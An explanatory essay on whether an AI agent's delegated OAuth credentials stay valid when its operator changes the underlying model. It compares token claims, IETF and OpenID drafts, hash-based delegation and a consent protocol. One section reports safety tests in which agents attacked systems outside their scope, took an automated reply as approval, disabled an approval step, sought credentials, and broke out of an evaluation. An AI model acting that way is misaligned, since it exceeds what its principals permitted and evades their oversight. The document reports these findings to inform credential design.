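# Tying an AI agent's delegated credentials to a model version or to its principal

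## What a delegated credential contains and what a model update changes

A delegated credential is a token or certificate that an AI agent uses to show a service that it may do certain things for someone else. An AI agent here is a program built around a language model that plans a task and carries it out through other software, such as by reading files, signing in to accounts, sending messages or making payments. The principal is the person or organisation that grants the authority. The operator runs the agent and chooses its model and configuration (the standing instructions, tools and settings around the model). The operator is sometimes the principal but often a vendor. The relying service receives the credential and decides whether to act on it.

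Operators fairly often replace the models behind their agents, and someone then has to decide whether the existing credentials are still valid. Exact binding makes a credential valid only while a named model and configuration are in use. Relationship binding ties it to the agent service, or to the principal's grant to that service, regardless of which model is running.

For example, a small firm authorises an agent for 90 days to negotiate with its suppliers and place orders of up to $5,000 each. On day 30 the operator moves the agent to a newer model. On day 31 the agent sends a supplier an order for $4,800, and the credential passes the checks in the supplier's ordering service.

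It is unclear whether the firm authorised that order. It approved an agent service by name, perhaps after watching it negotiate a few small purchases, but all of that experience was with the old model. The operator has to decide whether the firm's approval covers the new model, or whether to tell the firm or ask again. The supplier has to decide whether to ship. If the firm later disowns the order, the supplier may already have sent the goods and face a dispute over who agreed to what.

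Some of the firm's protection does not depend on the model. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to let an agent buy a flight. The user can put a card number in the agent's prompt, tell the agent to keep to a budget, and rely on the model to obey. Or a booking service can hold the card and enforce the spending limit itself. A limit that the service enforces still applies after the model changes. Likewise, the supplier's software can reject an order for $5,001 whichever model drafted it.

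But the firm's grant leaves much to the agent's judgement, including which supplier to use, what price to accept, and how many orders to place. Twenty orders at the cap would each be within the grant, but together they would come to $100,000. The new model may make these decisions better or worse than the old one, and the firm could not tell which from the cap.

### How the firm's authority reaches the supplier

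Programs usually get permission to act on a user's account with another service through OAuth 2.0, a standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). Before OAuth, users gave outside applications their passwords. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the problems this caused. Applications had to store the password, they had far more access than they needed, and users could not shut out one application without changing the password for all of them. OAuth instead gives each application its own credential, with a specific lifetime and limits on access.

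The standard has four roles. The resource owner is the principal, here the firm. The client is the application that makes requests on the owner's behalf, here the operator's agent platform. The resource server is the relying service, here the supplier's ordering service. The authorization server issues the tokens; the supplier may run it, or may trust somebody else's. With these four in place, the firm's approval travels as follows:

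1. The agent platform sends the firm's purchasing manager to the authorization server with a request for certain permissions.
2. She signs in there and approves the request. The platform never sees her password.
3. The authorization server sends her back to the platform with an authorization code, which stands for her approval.
4. The platform proves its own identity to the authorization server, hands over the code, and receives an access token. It may also receive a refresh token.
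5. The platform presents the access token to the supplier's ordering service, which checks it and, if it is valid, carries out the request.
6. When the access token expires, the platform sends the refresh token to the authorization server and gets a new access token. Nobody asks the manager anything.

The token's scope lists the permissions as short strings, whose meaning each service defines. OAuth has no built-in way to express a $5,000 order, so the supplier would have to define a string for it or use an extension that supports more detailed permissions.

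The access token need not state the 90-day period either. Access tokens are often short-lived, and the authorization server can enforce the longer period when it decides whether to accept the refresh token. *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (McGuinness, 2026), an individual proposal to the IETF without formal standing, includes an example in which the access token lasts 30 minutes. At that rate, an agent working around the clock would use 4,320 access tokens in 90 days, 2,880 of them after the model changed, all from one approval from the manager. The supplier sees only the access tokens, because Hardt's standard keeps refresh tokens between the client and the authorization server.

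The manager's approval may also be broader than she realizes. According to McGuinness, an agent platform currently registers with the authorization server once, under a single client identifier, and then runs many agents under it, one for each user session, task or workflow. Only the platform's identifier is visible to relying services. In the worked example, the user consents to the client as a whole, not to a particular session, let alone the model used in it.

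### Inside the token

An access token can be an opaque reference that the relying service looks up, or it can carry its contents with it. A common format for the latter is the JSON Web Token (JWT), a set of named fields, or claims, which the authorization server signs so that the recipient can detect any alteration. For the small firm, a token that also identifies the acting agent might look like this, with notes on the right:

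```
{
 "iss": "orders-auth",           the authorization server
 "aud": "supplier-orders",       the relying service
 "sub": "firm-purchasing",       the user: the small firm
 "client_id": "buying-agent",    the operator's platform
 "scope": "quotes.negotiate orders.create.max5000",
 "iat": 1770000005,              time of issue, in seconds
 "exp": 1770001805,              expiry, 30 minutes later
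 "cnf": { "jkt": "0ZcOCORZ" },   hash of the agent's key
 "act": { "sub": "sess-9f2c" }   the acting agent
}
```

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, is a standard that lets a program trade one token for another, and it defines the `act` claim. The claim is based on the distinction between delegation and impersonation. If the agent impersonates the firm, the token contains the firm's identity as `sub` and no `act`, so the supplier's service cannot distinguish the agent from the firm within the rights that the token confers. Under delegation, the token also contains the agent's own identity as `act`, so the supplier can see that the agent is acting for the firm.

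To request delegation, the platform submits one token for the party it represents and another for the party that will act. If it submits only the first, the result is impersonation rather than delegation.

If the firm's agent passes a subtask to another agent, the authorization server can nest one `act` inside another, with the current actor outermost. Under the token exchange standard, the relying service may base its decision only on the token's top-level claims and the current actor; earlier actors are listed only for information. The standard also limits `act` to the actor's identity, so an expiry date inside it would have no meaning.

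There is still no settled way to fill in `act` for agents. McGuinness (2026) notes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing specifications have no consistent profile for delegated actors across token types and no way to classify what kind of entity an actor is.

The `cnf` (confirmation) claim guards against theft of the token, which anyone with a copy could otherwise use. In the method described in *Proof-of-Possession Key Semantics for JSON Web Tokens (JWTs)* (Jones, Bradley and Tschofenig, 2016), the agent's software generates a key pair, keeps the private key, and sends the public key to the authorization server, which puts that key or an identifier for it in the claim. To use the token, the software must prove to the supplier that it has the private key, typically by signing a value the supplier has just chosen, so a copy of the token alone is not enough.

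Passing the supplier's test is good evidence of who is presenting the token, but it provides no evidence about the model, because the private key can be stored in the operator's software, outside the model's weights. The operator can change the model on day 30, keep the same key, and still pass the test.

Many agents have much cruder credentials than this. According to figures cited in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities. The rest let agents use shared API keys (45.6%), which are secret strings that programs use in place of passwords, or credentials inherited from human users. A supplier that receives a key shared among several of the firm's programs cannot tell which program is calling, so it is unlikely to be able to tell one model from another.

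### The parts of an agent

"The agent" in the firm's approval covers several things that last for different lengths of time. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the trained model, the configured agent, the running process and the authority a principal has delegated, and argue that conflating them leads to mismatched solutions. For the firm's case, it helps to add the parties on either side of the software. The durations below are rough.

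| Part | What it is | How long it usually lasts | What identifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The trained numbers that produce the model's output | Fixed for one version; months in service | A hash of the weights, or the provider's version name |
| Configuration | Standing instructions, tools, sampling settings, data sources | Until the next edit, possibly the same day | A hash of the settings |
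| Instance | One running session or task | Minutes to days | A session identifier or short-lived certificate |
| Deployment | The agent service that the operator runs under one name | Months or years | The client identifier |
| Operator | The party that runs the service | Years | Its legal name and its registration with the authorization server |
| Principal | The firm that grants the authority | Years, though this grant lasts 90 days | Its account identifier, `sub` |

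Any row can change while the others stay the same. Two deployments can run the same weights and behave quite differently because their instructions differ. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a single configuration can run as thousands of instances at once. The operator could sell the whole deployment to another company, which might keep the name, the client identifier and the model. The software the firm approved would then be under the control of a company it had not approved.

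The identifiers also differ in how precise they are and how easily they can be verified. A hash identifies weights exactly, but only someone who has the weights can compute it, and the customer of a closed model usually has only the provider's version name. (Whether an outsider can check that name is a separate problem.) A client identifier is much easier to verify, because the platform has to authenticate as that client, but it identifies the deployment, so it is the same before and after day 30.

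In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) place the operator one layer below the human user in a hierarchy of authority. In their account, the operator selects the models and tools, sets policies and provisions the credentials. The operator therefore both decides when to change the model and controls the credentials the agent needs to keep working. The firm that delegated the authority has no part in changing the model or managing the credentials unless its contract gives it one.

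### Five kinds of update, and who knows about them

The change on day 30 is the simplest case. The operator replaced one dated model name with another in its settings. Model providers commonly sell versions under dated names so that customers can stay on one version until they choose to move. The operator knows about the change because it made it, and the provider can see from its records that requests now go to a different version. The firm knows if the operator tells it, but the supplier has no direct way to find out.

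The operator may not know about a model change either if it uses an alias, a general name such as "latest" that the provider points to whichever version it currently recommends. When the provider points the alias to a new model, the operator's settings stay the same. The operator will find out if it reads the provider's notices, or if the provider returns the exact version name with each answer and the operator logs it. Otherwise, the operator could assure the firm in good faith that nothing has changed.

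If the usual model is overloaded or out of service, the operator's routing software may send the next step of a task to another one. McGuinness treats this as normal and says an instance may route single operations to other models, either as a fallback or because a smaller model can handle a minor job. For example, one model might spend an hour negotiating the price of cardboard boxes before another places the order. The operator's logs may record the switch, but a fallback can be over before anyone notices, and if the provider reroutes the step on its own side, even those logs may not show it.

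Editing an agent's prompt does not change the model's weights. If the operator changes the agent's standing instruction from "prefer the lowest price" to "prefer the fastest delivery", the edit would probably alter the firm's orders more than a minor model release would, but a credential tied only to the model version would not reflect it. The operator's staff know about the edit, but the model provider, which receives the new text with the agent's requests, has no particular reason to compare it with the old. Otsuka and colleagues list such changes among the reasons why a check at one point in time is incomplete, because the configuration can change after someone examines the agent at enrolment and before the agent acts.

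Adding a tool is the only update that the firm may learn about through OAuth. Suppose the operator connects the agent to the firm's accounting system to look up past invoices. The agent has no permission for that, so the platform must obtain authorization, and the manager sees a new request. If the tool needs no new permission, as with a public database of freight prices, the manager sees no request and only the operator knows about the tool. Surapani and colleagues observe that agents increasingly discover and combine tools as they work, and an operator that permits this may learn of a new tool afterward, from its logs.

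An ordinary OAuth token contains no record of these five updates. On day 31 the firm is still `firm-purchasing`, the platform is still `buying-agent`, and the scope and key can be the same as on day 29. Only the issue and expiry times have to differ, and those change every half hour anyway. When the platform refreshes its access token, the authorization server checks the client and the refresh token, but the standard procedure has no step for reporting the model. If the manager has approved wider permissions for a new tool, a later token may list more permissions in its scope, but the supplier sees only the permission, not the tool.

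The supplier also cannot infer a model update from the fields that do change. Tomorrow's task will have a new session identifier in `act` because it is a new session, whether or not the model has changed. McGuinness notes that a platform may also replace the model mid-session, while the proposal requires the identifier to stay the same throughout the session. Operators also routinely replace keys for security.

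OAuth deliberately does not specify what runs inside the client. Hardt writes that the term "client" does "not imply any particular implementation characteristics". This makes sense for ordinary software. A photo-sharing site that lets a printing service fetch a customer's pictures has little reason to care which version of the printing software is running. South and colleagues think that delegation to an agent need not differ much from how a calendar application gets access today, though they want more care because agents act autonomously. They say a third party such as the supplier should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human user, and that the agent has the necessary permissions. A credential can meet all three requirements without mentioning a model, although their framework also allows for other facts about the agent, such as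 its capabilities and failure modes.

Recent proposals for agents differ on whether to add a field for the model. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) covers user consent, key-bound tokens and the safe rotation of refresh tokens, but it defines no new token claims and so adds no such field. McGuinness proposes an optional one, though the authorization server would still depend on the issuer of the model information to report a change.

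## Naming a model, describing it, and making it a condition

A credential can include a model's version in three ways, and each has a different effect when the operator replaces the model. The version can be part of the agent's identifier, so that a new version counts as a new agent. It can be a descriptive claim beside an identifier that stays the same. Or it can be a condition of the agent's authority, which ends once the condition is no longer met.

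Suppose the small firm's agent ran on a model called Atlas 7.3 for 30 days, and the operator then moved it to Atlas 8.0. (Atlas is an invented model from McGuinness's examples.) If the version is part of the identifier, the field for the acting agent might look like this before the change:

```
"act": { "sub": "buying-agent/atlas-7.3" }
```

From day 30, new tokens would contain `buying-agent/atlas-8.0`. The supplier's ordering service has no record of that identifier, so anything the supplier attached to the old one, such as a credit limit or a block, does not carry over. An agent blocked for placing absurd orders could therefore return after a minor model release. The authorization server's record of the firm's grant also names the old agent, so somebody has to enrol the new one and decide whether the grant covers it.

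Otsuka and colleagues describe a zero-trust identity framework that comes close to this. It uses decentralized identifiers (DIDs), which do not depend on a central identity provider. Each DID has an associated document, which in this framework contains a hash of the model's parameters and software version, so that any change to the model invalidates the agent's identity. Because the hash is in the document and not necessarily in the identifier, a supplier that reads only the identifier in a token could miss the change.

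A descriptive claim leaves the identifier alone:

```
"act": {
  "sub": "sess-9f2c",
  "agent_model": { "id": "atlas", "version": "7.3" }
}
```

After the change, the next token can list "8.0" instead of "7.3" and keep the same identifier and permissions. The supplier can log the new version or ignore it. A token issued before the change still lists "7.3" until it expires.

A condition needs two pieces of information: the model on which the authority depends and the model now in use. This fragment shows a token from day 31, with an invented field called `only_if`:

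```
"act": {
  "sub": "sess-9f2c",
  "agent_model": { "id": "atlas", "version": "8.0" }
},
"only_if": { "id": "atlas", "version": "7.3" }
```

The supplier's service compares the two and rejects the order, even though the token has a valid signature and has not expired. Without `agent_model`, it would have nothing to compare, so a condition on the model is only as reliable as the description it tests. A service that did not recognise `only_if` would probably ignore it and accept the order. The authorization server could prevent that by making the comparison itself and refusing to issue tokens after the change.

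The condition can also be outside the token. In McGuinness's worked example, a project tracker lets an agent edit issues only if `agent_model` shows version 7 or higher, and agents with older models can only read them. The token contains only a description, which the tracker's policy turns into a condition. The operator might not learn of the rule until it rolls the agent back to an older model and the edits stop working.

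A minimum version is less strict than an exact match, since Atlas 8.0 would pass, but it is easy to get wrong. Scout 2.0, a smaller model in the same example, would fail a test of the version number alone, although its numbering is unrelated to Atlas's. The version is also a string, and software that compares strings as text puts "10.0" before "7". A workable rule would probably have to name each accepted model and set a separate minimum for it. McGuinness provides no registry of model names, so the supplier would have to agree on them with whoever issues the model information.

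It also matters who can restore the agent's access. The supplier can edit its own policy in a few minutes, but if the condition is in a document the firm signed, the operator has to go back to the firm.

### The claims in the Agent Instance Profile

McGuinness's *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (the Profile) treats the model as a description. An attester, typically part of the operator's own platform, signs a statement about the running agent. The platform submits this statement when it requests a token, and the authorization server copies some of the contents into the access token. The Profile defines four claims for the statement:

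| Claim | Required? | Content |
|---|---|---|
| `agent_instance_id` | Yes | An identifier for one running session or task |
| `agent_platform` | No | The software that runs the agent, for example its name and major version |
| `agent_model` | No | The primary model: an `id` and, optionally, a `version` |
| `agent_runtime` | No | Evidence about the environment in which the agent runs |

The attester must keep `agent_instance_id` the same for the life of the instance and may not use the same value for two instances. It also may not derive the value from the agent's key, because McGuinness wants the identity to stay the same when the key changes.

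The authorization server must reject a statement without an instance identifier, but it can accept one without a model. An operator can therefore comply with the Profile without ever disclosing which model it uses. Even if the operator discloses the model, the supplier may not see it, because the authorization server's local policy determines which optional claims go into the access token. A supplier with a rule about models has to decide what to do with orders that arrive without the claim. If it accepts them, an operator can avoid the rule by leaving the claim out.

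The `agent_model` claim describes only the primary model configured for the instance when the attester signed the statement. Routing individual steps to other models does not invalidate the claim, so the token can correctly list the model that negotiated the price of the cardboard boxes even though the fallback model sends the order to the supplier.

The result is different if the platform starts a sub-agent with its own token. In McGuinness's example, an agent on Atlas 7.3 has a sub-agent on Scout 2.0 summarise a long discussion. The sub-agent has its own instance identifier and signed statement, and its token lists Scout 2.0. So a relying service may learn about a smaller model if the platform runs it as a sub-agent, but not if the platform merely routes a step to it, even though the model could do the same work in both cases.

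When the operator changes the primary model, the attester must issue a fresh statement before the instance obtains further tokens. The instance identifier stays the same. In fact, if the platform includes a fresh statement when it uses a refresh token, the authorization server must reject the request unless the statement has the original identifier and comes from the original attester. An operator that treated the updated agent as a new instance would have to obtain its tokens another way, such as through a new grant. (The Profile also allows a refresh without a fresh statement, in which case any model information in the new token is a copy of the old.)

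This continuity applies only within one instance, and McGuinness recommends that an instance last no longer than the task or session it represents. Across sessions, the client identifier and the firm's account link the firm's orders.

None of the four claims covers the agent's standing instructions, so a condition on `agent_model` would still pass even if the operator told the agent to prioritize fast delivery over low prices.

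The details of the Profile may change. The IETF's page lists the draft as version 00, last updated on 4 July 2026, and it expires on 5 January 2027. The Profile depends on the general mechanism in *OAuth 2.0 Client Instance Assertion* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft that the IETF now marks as replaced by another. McGuinness also says that the claim names are open to revision.

### The OpenID proposals

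The OpenID Foundation maintains OpenID Connect, a sign-in standard that builds on OAuth by adding an ID token. This token contains information about the user who signed in. Two proposals from 2025 would also put information about agents into identity tokens.

In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the Foundation, South (2025) argues that a client identifier gives services too little information about an agent, and that the agent's identity should also include its model, version and capabilities so that services can base access on risk. South expects companies to begin by treating agents much like service accounts, which are accounts for software rather than people. The agent's identity token would have extra fields such as `agent_model`, `agent_provider` and `agent_version`.

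These fields are descriptions because they supplement the identifier and aren't part of it. But South says that an agent's attributes can influence its entitlements, so a service could also use the fields as conditions. The paper gives the field names only as examples and cites OpenID Connect for Agents as an attempt to standardise such claims.

Nagabhushanaradhya (2025), in *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0*, specifies the fields in more detail. The model, the provider and the instance identifier are mandatory, and the version is recommended. The example ID token includes these lines:

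```
"sub": "agent_instance_789",
"agent_model": "gpt-4",
"agent_version": "2025-03",
"agent_provider": "openai.com",
"agent_instance_id": "agent_instance_789",
"delegator_sub": "user_456"
```

This is also a description, because the token's delegation record lists `agent_instance_789` as the recipient and omits GPT-4. The operator could therefore replace the model without changing that record. However, the proposal lacks the Profile's rule that the identifier must stay the same when the model changes. An operator could issue a new instance identifier with each model, which would in effect make the model part of the agent's name.

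The Profile closes one gap by requiring a token to name the model, but it only recommends including the version, so a token that lists only "gpt-4" would look the same after a move from one release of GPT-4 to the next. The name `agent_version` could also mislead. Nagabhushanaradhya defines it as the version of the model, but an operator might easily take it to mean the version of its own agent software and leave it unchanged on day 30.

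The proposal has two places where a model could become a condition. When an operator registers its agent, it can submit an `agent_models_supported` list. The authorization server could refuse tokens to an agent running a model not on the list, although the proposal does not specify this. But if the operator had listed Atlas 8.0 from the start, the change on day 30 would go through without anyone reconsidering the firm's approval.

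The other place is `delegation_constraints`, which contains the principal's restrictions on the agent, and relying services must enforce these. Nagabhushanaradhya's examples are time limits, resource restrictions and operational boundaries. The firm could add "Atlas 7.3 only", but the proposal has no standard name for such a constraint, and a supplier's software could not enforce a field it was not written to handle.

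### How a hash can turn a description into a condition

A model can also become a condition without anyone intending it. South and colleagues propose three tokens for delegating work to an agent:

- The user's ID token identifies the person or organisation, as in ordinary sign-in. An OpenID provider, the service that handles the sign-in, issues it.
- The agent's ID token identifies the agent. It can contain as little as a unique identifier or as much as full system documentation, including capabilities and limitations.
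- The delegation token authorises the agent to act for the user. The user signs it, and it contains references to the other two tokens along with its scope and an expiry time or a way to check for revocation.

The paper suggests a hash as one form that these references could take. A hash is a short value computed from a piece of data, and even a one-character change in the data produces a different value. With hashes, the firm's delegation token might contain:

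```
"user_ref":  "b81e...",   hash of the firm's ID token
"agent_ref": "4f7a...",   hash of the agent's ID token
"scope":     "orders.create.max5000",
"exp":       1777776000   day 90
```

Suppose the agent's ID token lists its model. The change on day 30 would then play out as follows:

1. On day 1, the agent has an ID token that lists Atlas 7.3. The purchasing manager signs a delegation token containing the hash of that ID token.
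2. On day 10, the agent presents all the tokens to the supplier. The supplier's service hashes the agent's ID token, gets the same value as in the delegation token, and accepts the order.
3. On day 30, the operator changes the model, and the agent gets a new ID token that lists Atlas 8.0.
4. On day 31, the agent presents the new ID token with the old delegation token. The hashes differ, and the supplier's service rejects the order.
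5. The operator cannot repair the delegation token, because it does not have the firm's signing key. The manager has to sign another one.

The delegation token contains *h* = *H*(*A*), where *A* is the agent's original ID token and *H* is the hash function. The supplier accepts a later ID token *A′* only if *H*(*A′*) = *h*. With a sound hash function, nobody can in practice find two different tokens with the same hash, so *A′* has to match *A* character for character. This makes every field in *A* a condition, even those that were there only for information. The firm's approval therefore ends with Atlas 7.3, although nobody wrote a rule that it should.

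Those fields include the token's dates. Nagabhushanaradhya's example ID token is valid for 24 hours. If the agent's ID token were renewed that often, the delegation would fail after a day, even though Atlas 7.3 was still running, and the manager would have to sign about 90 delegation tokens in 90 days. The delegation token also contains a hash of the firm's own ID token, so renewing that token would cause the same problem. Taken literally, the hashes tie the firm's approval to two particular documents, which is stricter than tying it to a model.

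It can also penalize an operator for promptly obtaining an accurate ID token after the change. That operator will fail the supplier's check, while one that keeps presenting the agent's old token will still pass if the token has not expired.

The simplest way to avoid all this is to refer to the agent by its identifier:

```
"agent_ref": { "iss": "openid-provider", "sub": "buying-agent" }
```

The supplier's service then checks that the agent's current ID token comes from the named issuer and has the named identifier. The issuer can renew the token and update the model recorded in it without breaking the delegation. South and colleagues' framework allows this because it gives the hash only as an example of a reference.

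The relying service often needs a description that can be updated. South and colleagues give the example of a physician's agent that can read text but cannot process video. A telemedicine portal that knew this could ask a person to review a recorded assessment the agent had missed. Once a new model can process video, a reference by identifier lets the issuer correct the description without a new signature from the physician. But the physician has then also approved whatever the issuer later writes about the agent, including changes she might have objected to.

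As a compromise, the firm's delegation token could contain a hash that covers the operator's legal name and the agent's identifier but not the model or the dates. Changing the model would then not affect the delegation, but selling the service to another company would end it, provided the issuer updated the operator's name.

If the firm instead wants its approval to end when the model changes, it would do better to write "Atlas 7.3" in the delegation token in plain text than to rely on the hash. The manager could then read what she was signing, and the supplier's service could report exactly which requirement had failed. The hash would also work if it covered only the model and version, so that routine renewals did not break the delegation. But it would not keep the model secret for long, because anyone could hash the names of the models on the market and look for a match.

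In either form, the condition works only if the issuer learns of the change and the agent's ID tokens expire quickly. If the tokens last 30 minutes, the operator can keep presenting one that lists Atlas 7.3 for at most half an hour after the issuer stops renewing it, but with 24-hour tokens the agent could keep placing orders under the old description for most of a day.

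## Tying authority to an exact model and configuration

If the firm writes "Atlas 7.3" into its delegation token, its approval ends when the operator moves to Atlas 8.0. The argument for wanting this is about evidence:

1. A principal grants authority because of evidence about how the agent behaves.
2. That evidence is about the version that somebody observed.
3. A new version may behave differently with the same permissions.
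4. The authority should therefore lapse when the version changes, until somebody renews it.

A version here means the model and configuration together.

### Whether approvals rest on evidence

The purchasing manager who watched the agent negotiate a few small purchases had some evidence. Another manager might approve the same agent because the operator is a well-known company, because the contract makes the operator pay for bad orders, or because the supplier's software enforces the $5,000 cap. Those three reasons still hold on day 31. Some people approve things with hardly any reason. Kadaboina (2026), in *Anumati*, recalls building a system to record acceptance of terms of service at a consumer technology company, where the median time on the acceptance screen was under four seconds.

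So the argument applies only to authority that depends on the agent's judgement, not to the cap. A firm that accepted the argument could let the new model keep requesting quotes and withdraw only its permission to place orders.

### How much of the evidence carries over

Suppose the agent placed 60 orders in its first 30 days and all were sound. If each order has the same independent chance *p* of being bad, the probability of 60 good ones is (1 − *p*)^60. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 4.9%, so the firm can be 95% confident that the true rate of bad orders is below that. The firm has no orders from Atlas 8.0, so strictly speaking it has no upper limit on that version's rate.

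That seems too strict. The new model has the same instructions, tools and operator, and its developer presumably trained it for similar work. If the firm counts each old order as a quarter of a new one, the 60 orders become 15 and the limit rises to about 18%. That weight is arbitrary, and the right one depends on how much successive versions differ. The firm was also extrapolating from the start, since the manager watched small purchases and then authorised orders of up to $5,000.

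Published safety tests are tied more closely to a version because they name the model. A principal who relied on a test of Atlas 7.3 has no result for Atlas 8.0 until somebody repeats the test on it. But a published test probably did not use this operator's instructions and tools.

### What changes between versions

On 28 September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, published a comparison of OpenAI models that found a large difference between successive models. In simulated security tests with a defined scope, GPT-5.5 never completed an unsanctioned attack on software outside that scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 6.3% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Customers should not expect these rates, because AISI had switched off the developer's cyber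 classifiers, which are meant to block such attacks. AISI also cautions that the model may have acted differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

The scope in these tests was an instruction to the model, like "buy only what we need" in a prompt. A model that follows such instructions less strictly could ignore them without exceeding the permissions in its token.

GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before acting, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval. An operator could have had the same reply in place for months without consequence, because its old model never asked.

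OpenAI's tests had the opposite result. After its agents broke out of an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether models exceed their permitted scope when a task is difficult or impossible. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. The two results are compatible because the tasks differed. But a firm that had seen only one result would have wrongly predicted the other, so it cannot assume that a newer model is either safer or more dangerous.

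OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, which covers browsing and workplace tasks, is the nearest comparison to the firm's agent. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, including unauthorised transactions. However, OpenAI was assessing its own product, and it compared models, not any operator's finished agent.

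Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a security vendor's account, describes a simulation of 54,218 tasks that recorded 34 flags of severity three or higher for Astra and 73 for Sol. In one of the Astra cases, the model turned off the approval step for individual actions and then scheduled an automation. Astra had fewer misalignment flags than Sol overall, but more for searching for credentials. A service operator concerned mainly about stolen credentials could therefore regard the upgrade as a step backwards.

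If Sol ran as many tasks as Astra, it had about one serious flag per 740 tasks, compared with one per 1,600 for Astra. At those rates, 60 orders would have an 8% chance of producing at least one incident with Sol and a 4% chance with Astra, so the manager would most likely see nothing wrong with either. Her own experience can show her that a model is often bad at buying, but only much larger tests can measure rare and serious failures.

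A switch to another company's model may be a bigger change than an upgrade. AISI ran a single cyber security challenge 122 times across several models and later found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cyber classifiers disabled, took the other two. These are counts rather than rates, but they suggest that operators should choose fallback models carefully.

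A new version may also be able to do more with the same access. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of its research systems in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. The median run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours, so what looks like a minor release cut the time by almost two thirds. If a firm gave its agent broad access to an internal system because the old model could do little harm there, it would have to reconsider that access when the model changed.

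### From "may differ" to "should lapse"

Together, the tests are good evidence that a new version may behave differently. This alone does not show that authority should lapse, because stopping the agent also has drawbacks.

Suppose the firm thinks there is a one-in-five chance that Atlas 8.0 makes bad orders 10 percentage points more often than Atlas 7.3, and that otherwise the two are equally good. A bad order costs $1,000 on average. At two orders a day, 120 orders remain in the 90-day grant, so the expected extra loss is:

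0.2 × 0.10 × 120 × $1,000 = $2,400

A lapse saves the $2,400 only if the renewal would reveal that the new model is worse. If the probability of that is *r*, the expected saving is *r* × $2,400. If stopping for renewal costs $500, the lapse is worthwhile only when *r* is above about 21%. A trial of the new model on realistic purchases might reach that probability. A form that asks the manager to click "approve" again probably would not, and neither would software that only records the new version's name.

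In *HDP*, Dalugoda (2026) proposes renewing a person's authorisation for reasons other than a change of model. A Human Delegation Provenance (HDP) token records that authorisation for one session and expires after 24 hours by default. It can optionally include a fingerprint of each agent in the chain. Dalugoda would issue a new token when a long session has used up its permitted delegation steps, needs a wider scope, or has reached a high-risk action. Under a rule like this, the manager could be asked about an unusually large order whichever model had drafted it, but she would not be asked about 20 ordinary-looking orders that a new model should never have placed.

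### The Agent Consent and Adherence Protocol

Kadaboina's Agent Consent and Adherence Protocol (ACAP), which is for agents that call other agents, does tie consent to a version. Suppose the supplier's ordering service is an agent whose terms forbid buyers to pass its quotes to competitors. OAuth can establish that the firm's agent may request a quote, but it does not record whether the agent has accepted those terms. This matters to the firm because, as Kadaboina points out, the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act allows a contract made by an electronic agent to bind the agent's principal even if the principal knows nothing about the contract.

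The protocol works as follows:

1. The supplier publishes a policy document with a version number, a hash and a list of clauses. Each clause has a permanent identifier.
2. Before its first request, the firm's agent sends a consent record. For every clause, the record states whether the agent understood it and whether it disputes it. The agent can accept the policy, reject it or accept it conditionally, in which case the supplier blocks only the functions that the disputed clauses govern.
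3. Before each action, the agent sends an adherence event, which cites the relevant clause, gives a decision and explains the reasoning.

Each consent record also contains a fingerprint called `caller_capability_hash`. It covers:

- the model identifier;
- the tool manifest, which lists the agent's tools;
- the reasoning configuration, meaning the system prompt, the temperature (a setting for how random the output is), and any chain-of-thought or retrieval settings that affect how the agent interprets the policy.

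The agent's software puts these fields in a single object and leaves the hash field empty, since a hash cannot include its own value. It writes the object in a canonical form, so the same content always produces the same bytes, and computes a SHA-256 hash. The fields include the retrieval settings but not the retrieved documents, so the operator could add a misleading price list without changing the hash.

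Kadaboina's reason for the fingerprint is that "the reasoning entity that consented may not be the reasoning entity that acts". One model might record that it understood a ban on aggregating data, and a fine-tuned replacement might then interpret "aggregating" differently. This applies the argument from evidence to the supplier, whose evidence that the agent will follow the terms is the old model's reading of them. That evidence is weaker once another model takes over.

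Three events require what Kadaboina calls re-consent:

| Trigger | Cause | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| `POLICY_BUMP` | The supplier publishes a new policy | Fetch it, compare it with the old one and consent again |
| `CAPABILITY_CHANGE` | The agent's fingerprint changes | Re-evaluate every clause |
| `PRINCIPAL_CHANGE` | The human principal changes | Consent afresh under the new principal's identifier |

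The calling agent does all of this itself. On day 30, Atlas 8.0 reads and accepts the supplier's terms without anyone asking the purchasing manager. The supplier gets a new record of how the agent reads its terms, but the firm does not learn whether the new model is good at buying.

Even the supplier may learn less than it seems. In Kadaboina's demonstration, a Gemini model interprets the clauses, and two runs on the same policy can produce different results. Kadaboina therefore recommends a deterministic method in production, such as fixed rules or a stored model output that the software looks up by clause and by the agent's stated intention. But fixed rules give the same answer whichever model runs the agent, and a stored output may have come from the old model. The new record would then combine an up-to-date fingerprint with an interpretation that Atlas 8.0 did not produce.

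Consent need not end whenever the fingerprint changes. The record's `valid_until` field contains either a date or one of three settings:

- `on_version_bump` ends consent when the supplier changes its policy. (The "version" is the policy's, not the model's.)
- `on_capability_change` ends it when the fingerprint changes.
- `on_any_change` ends it in either case.

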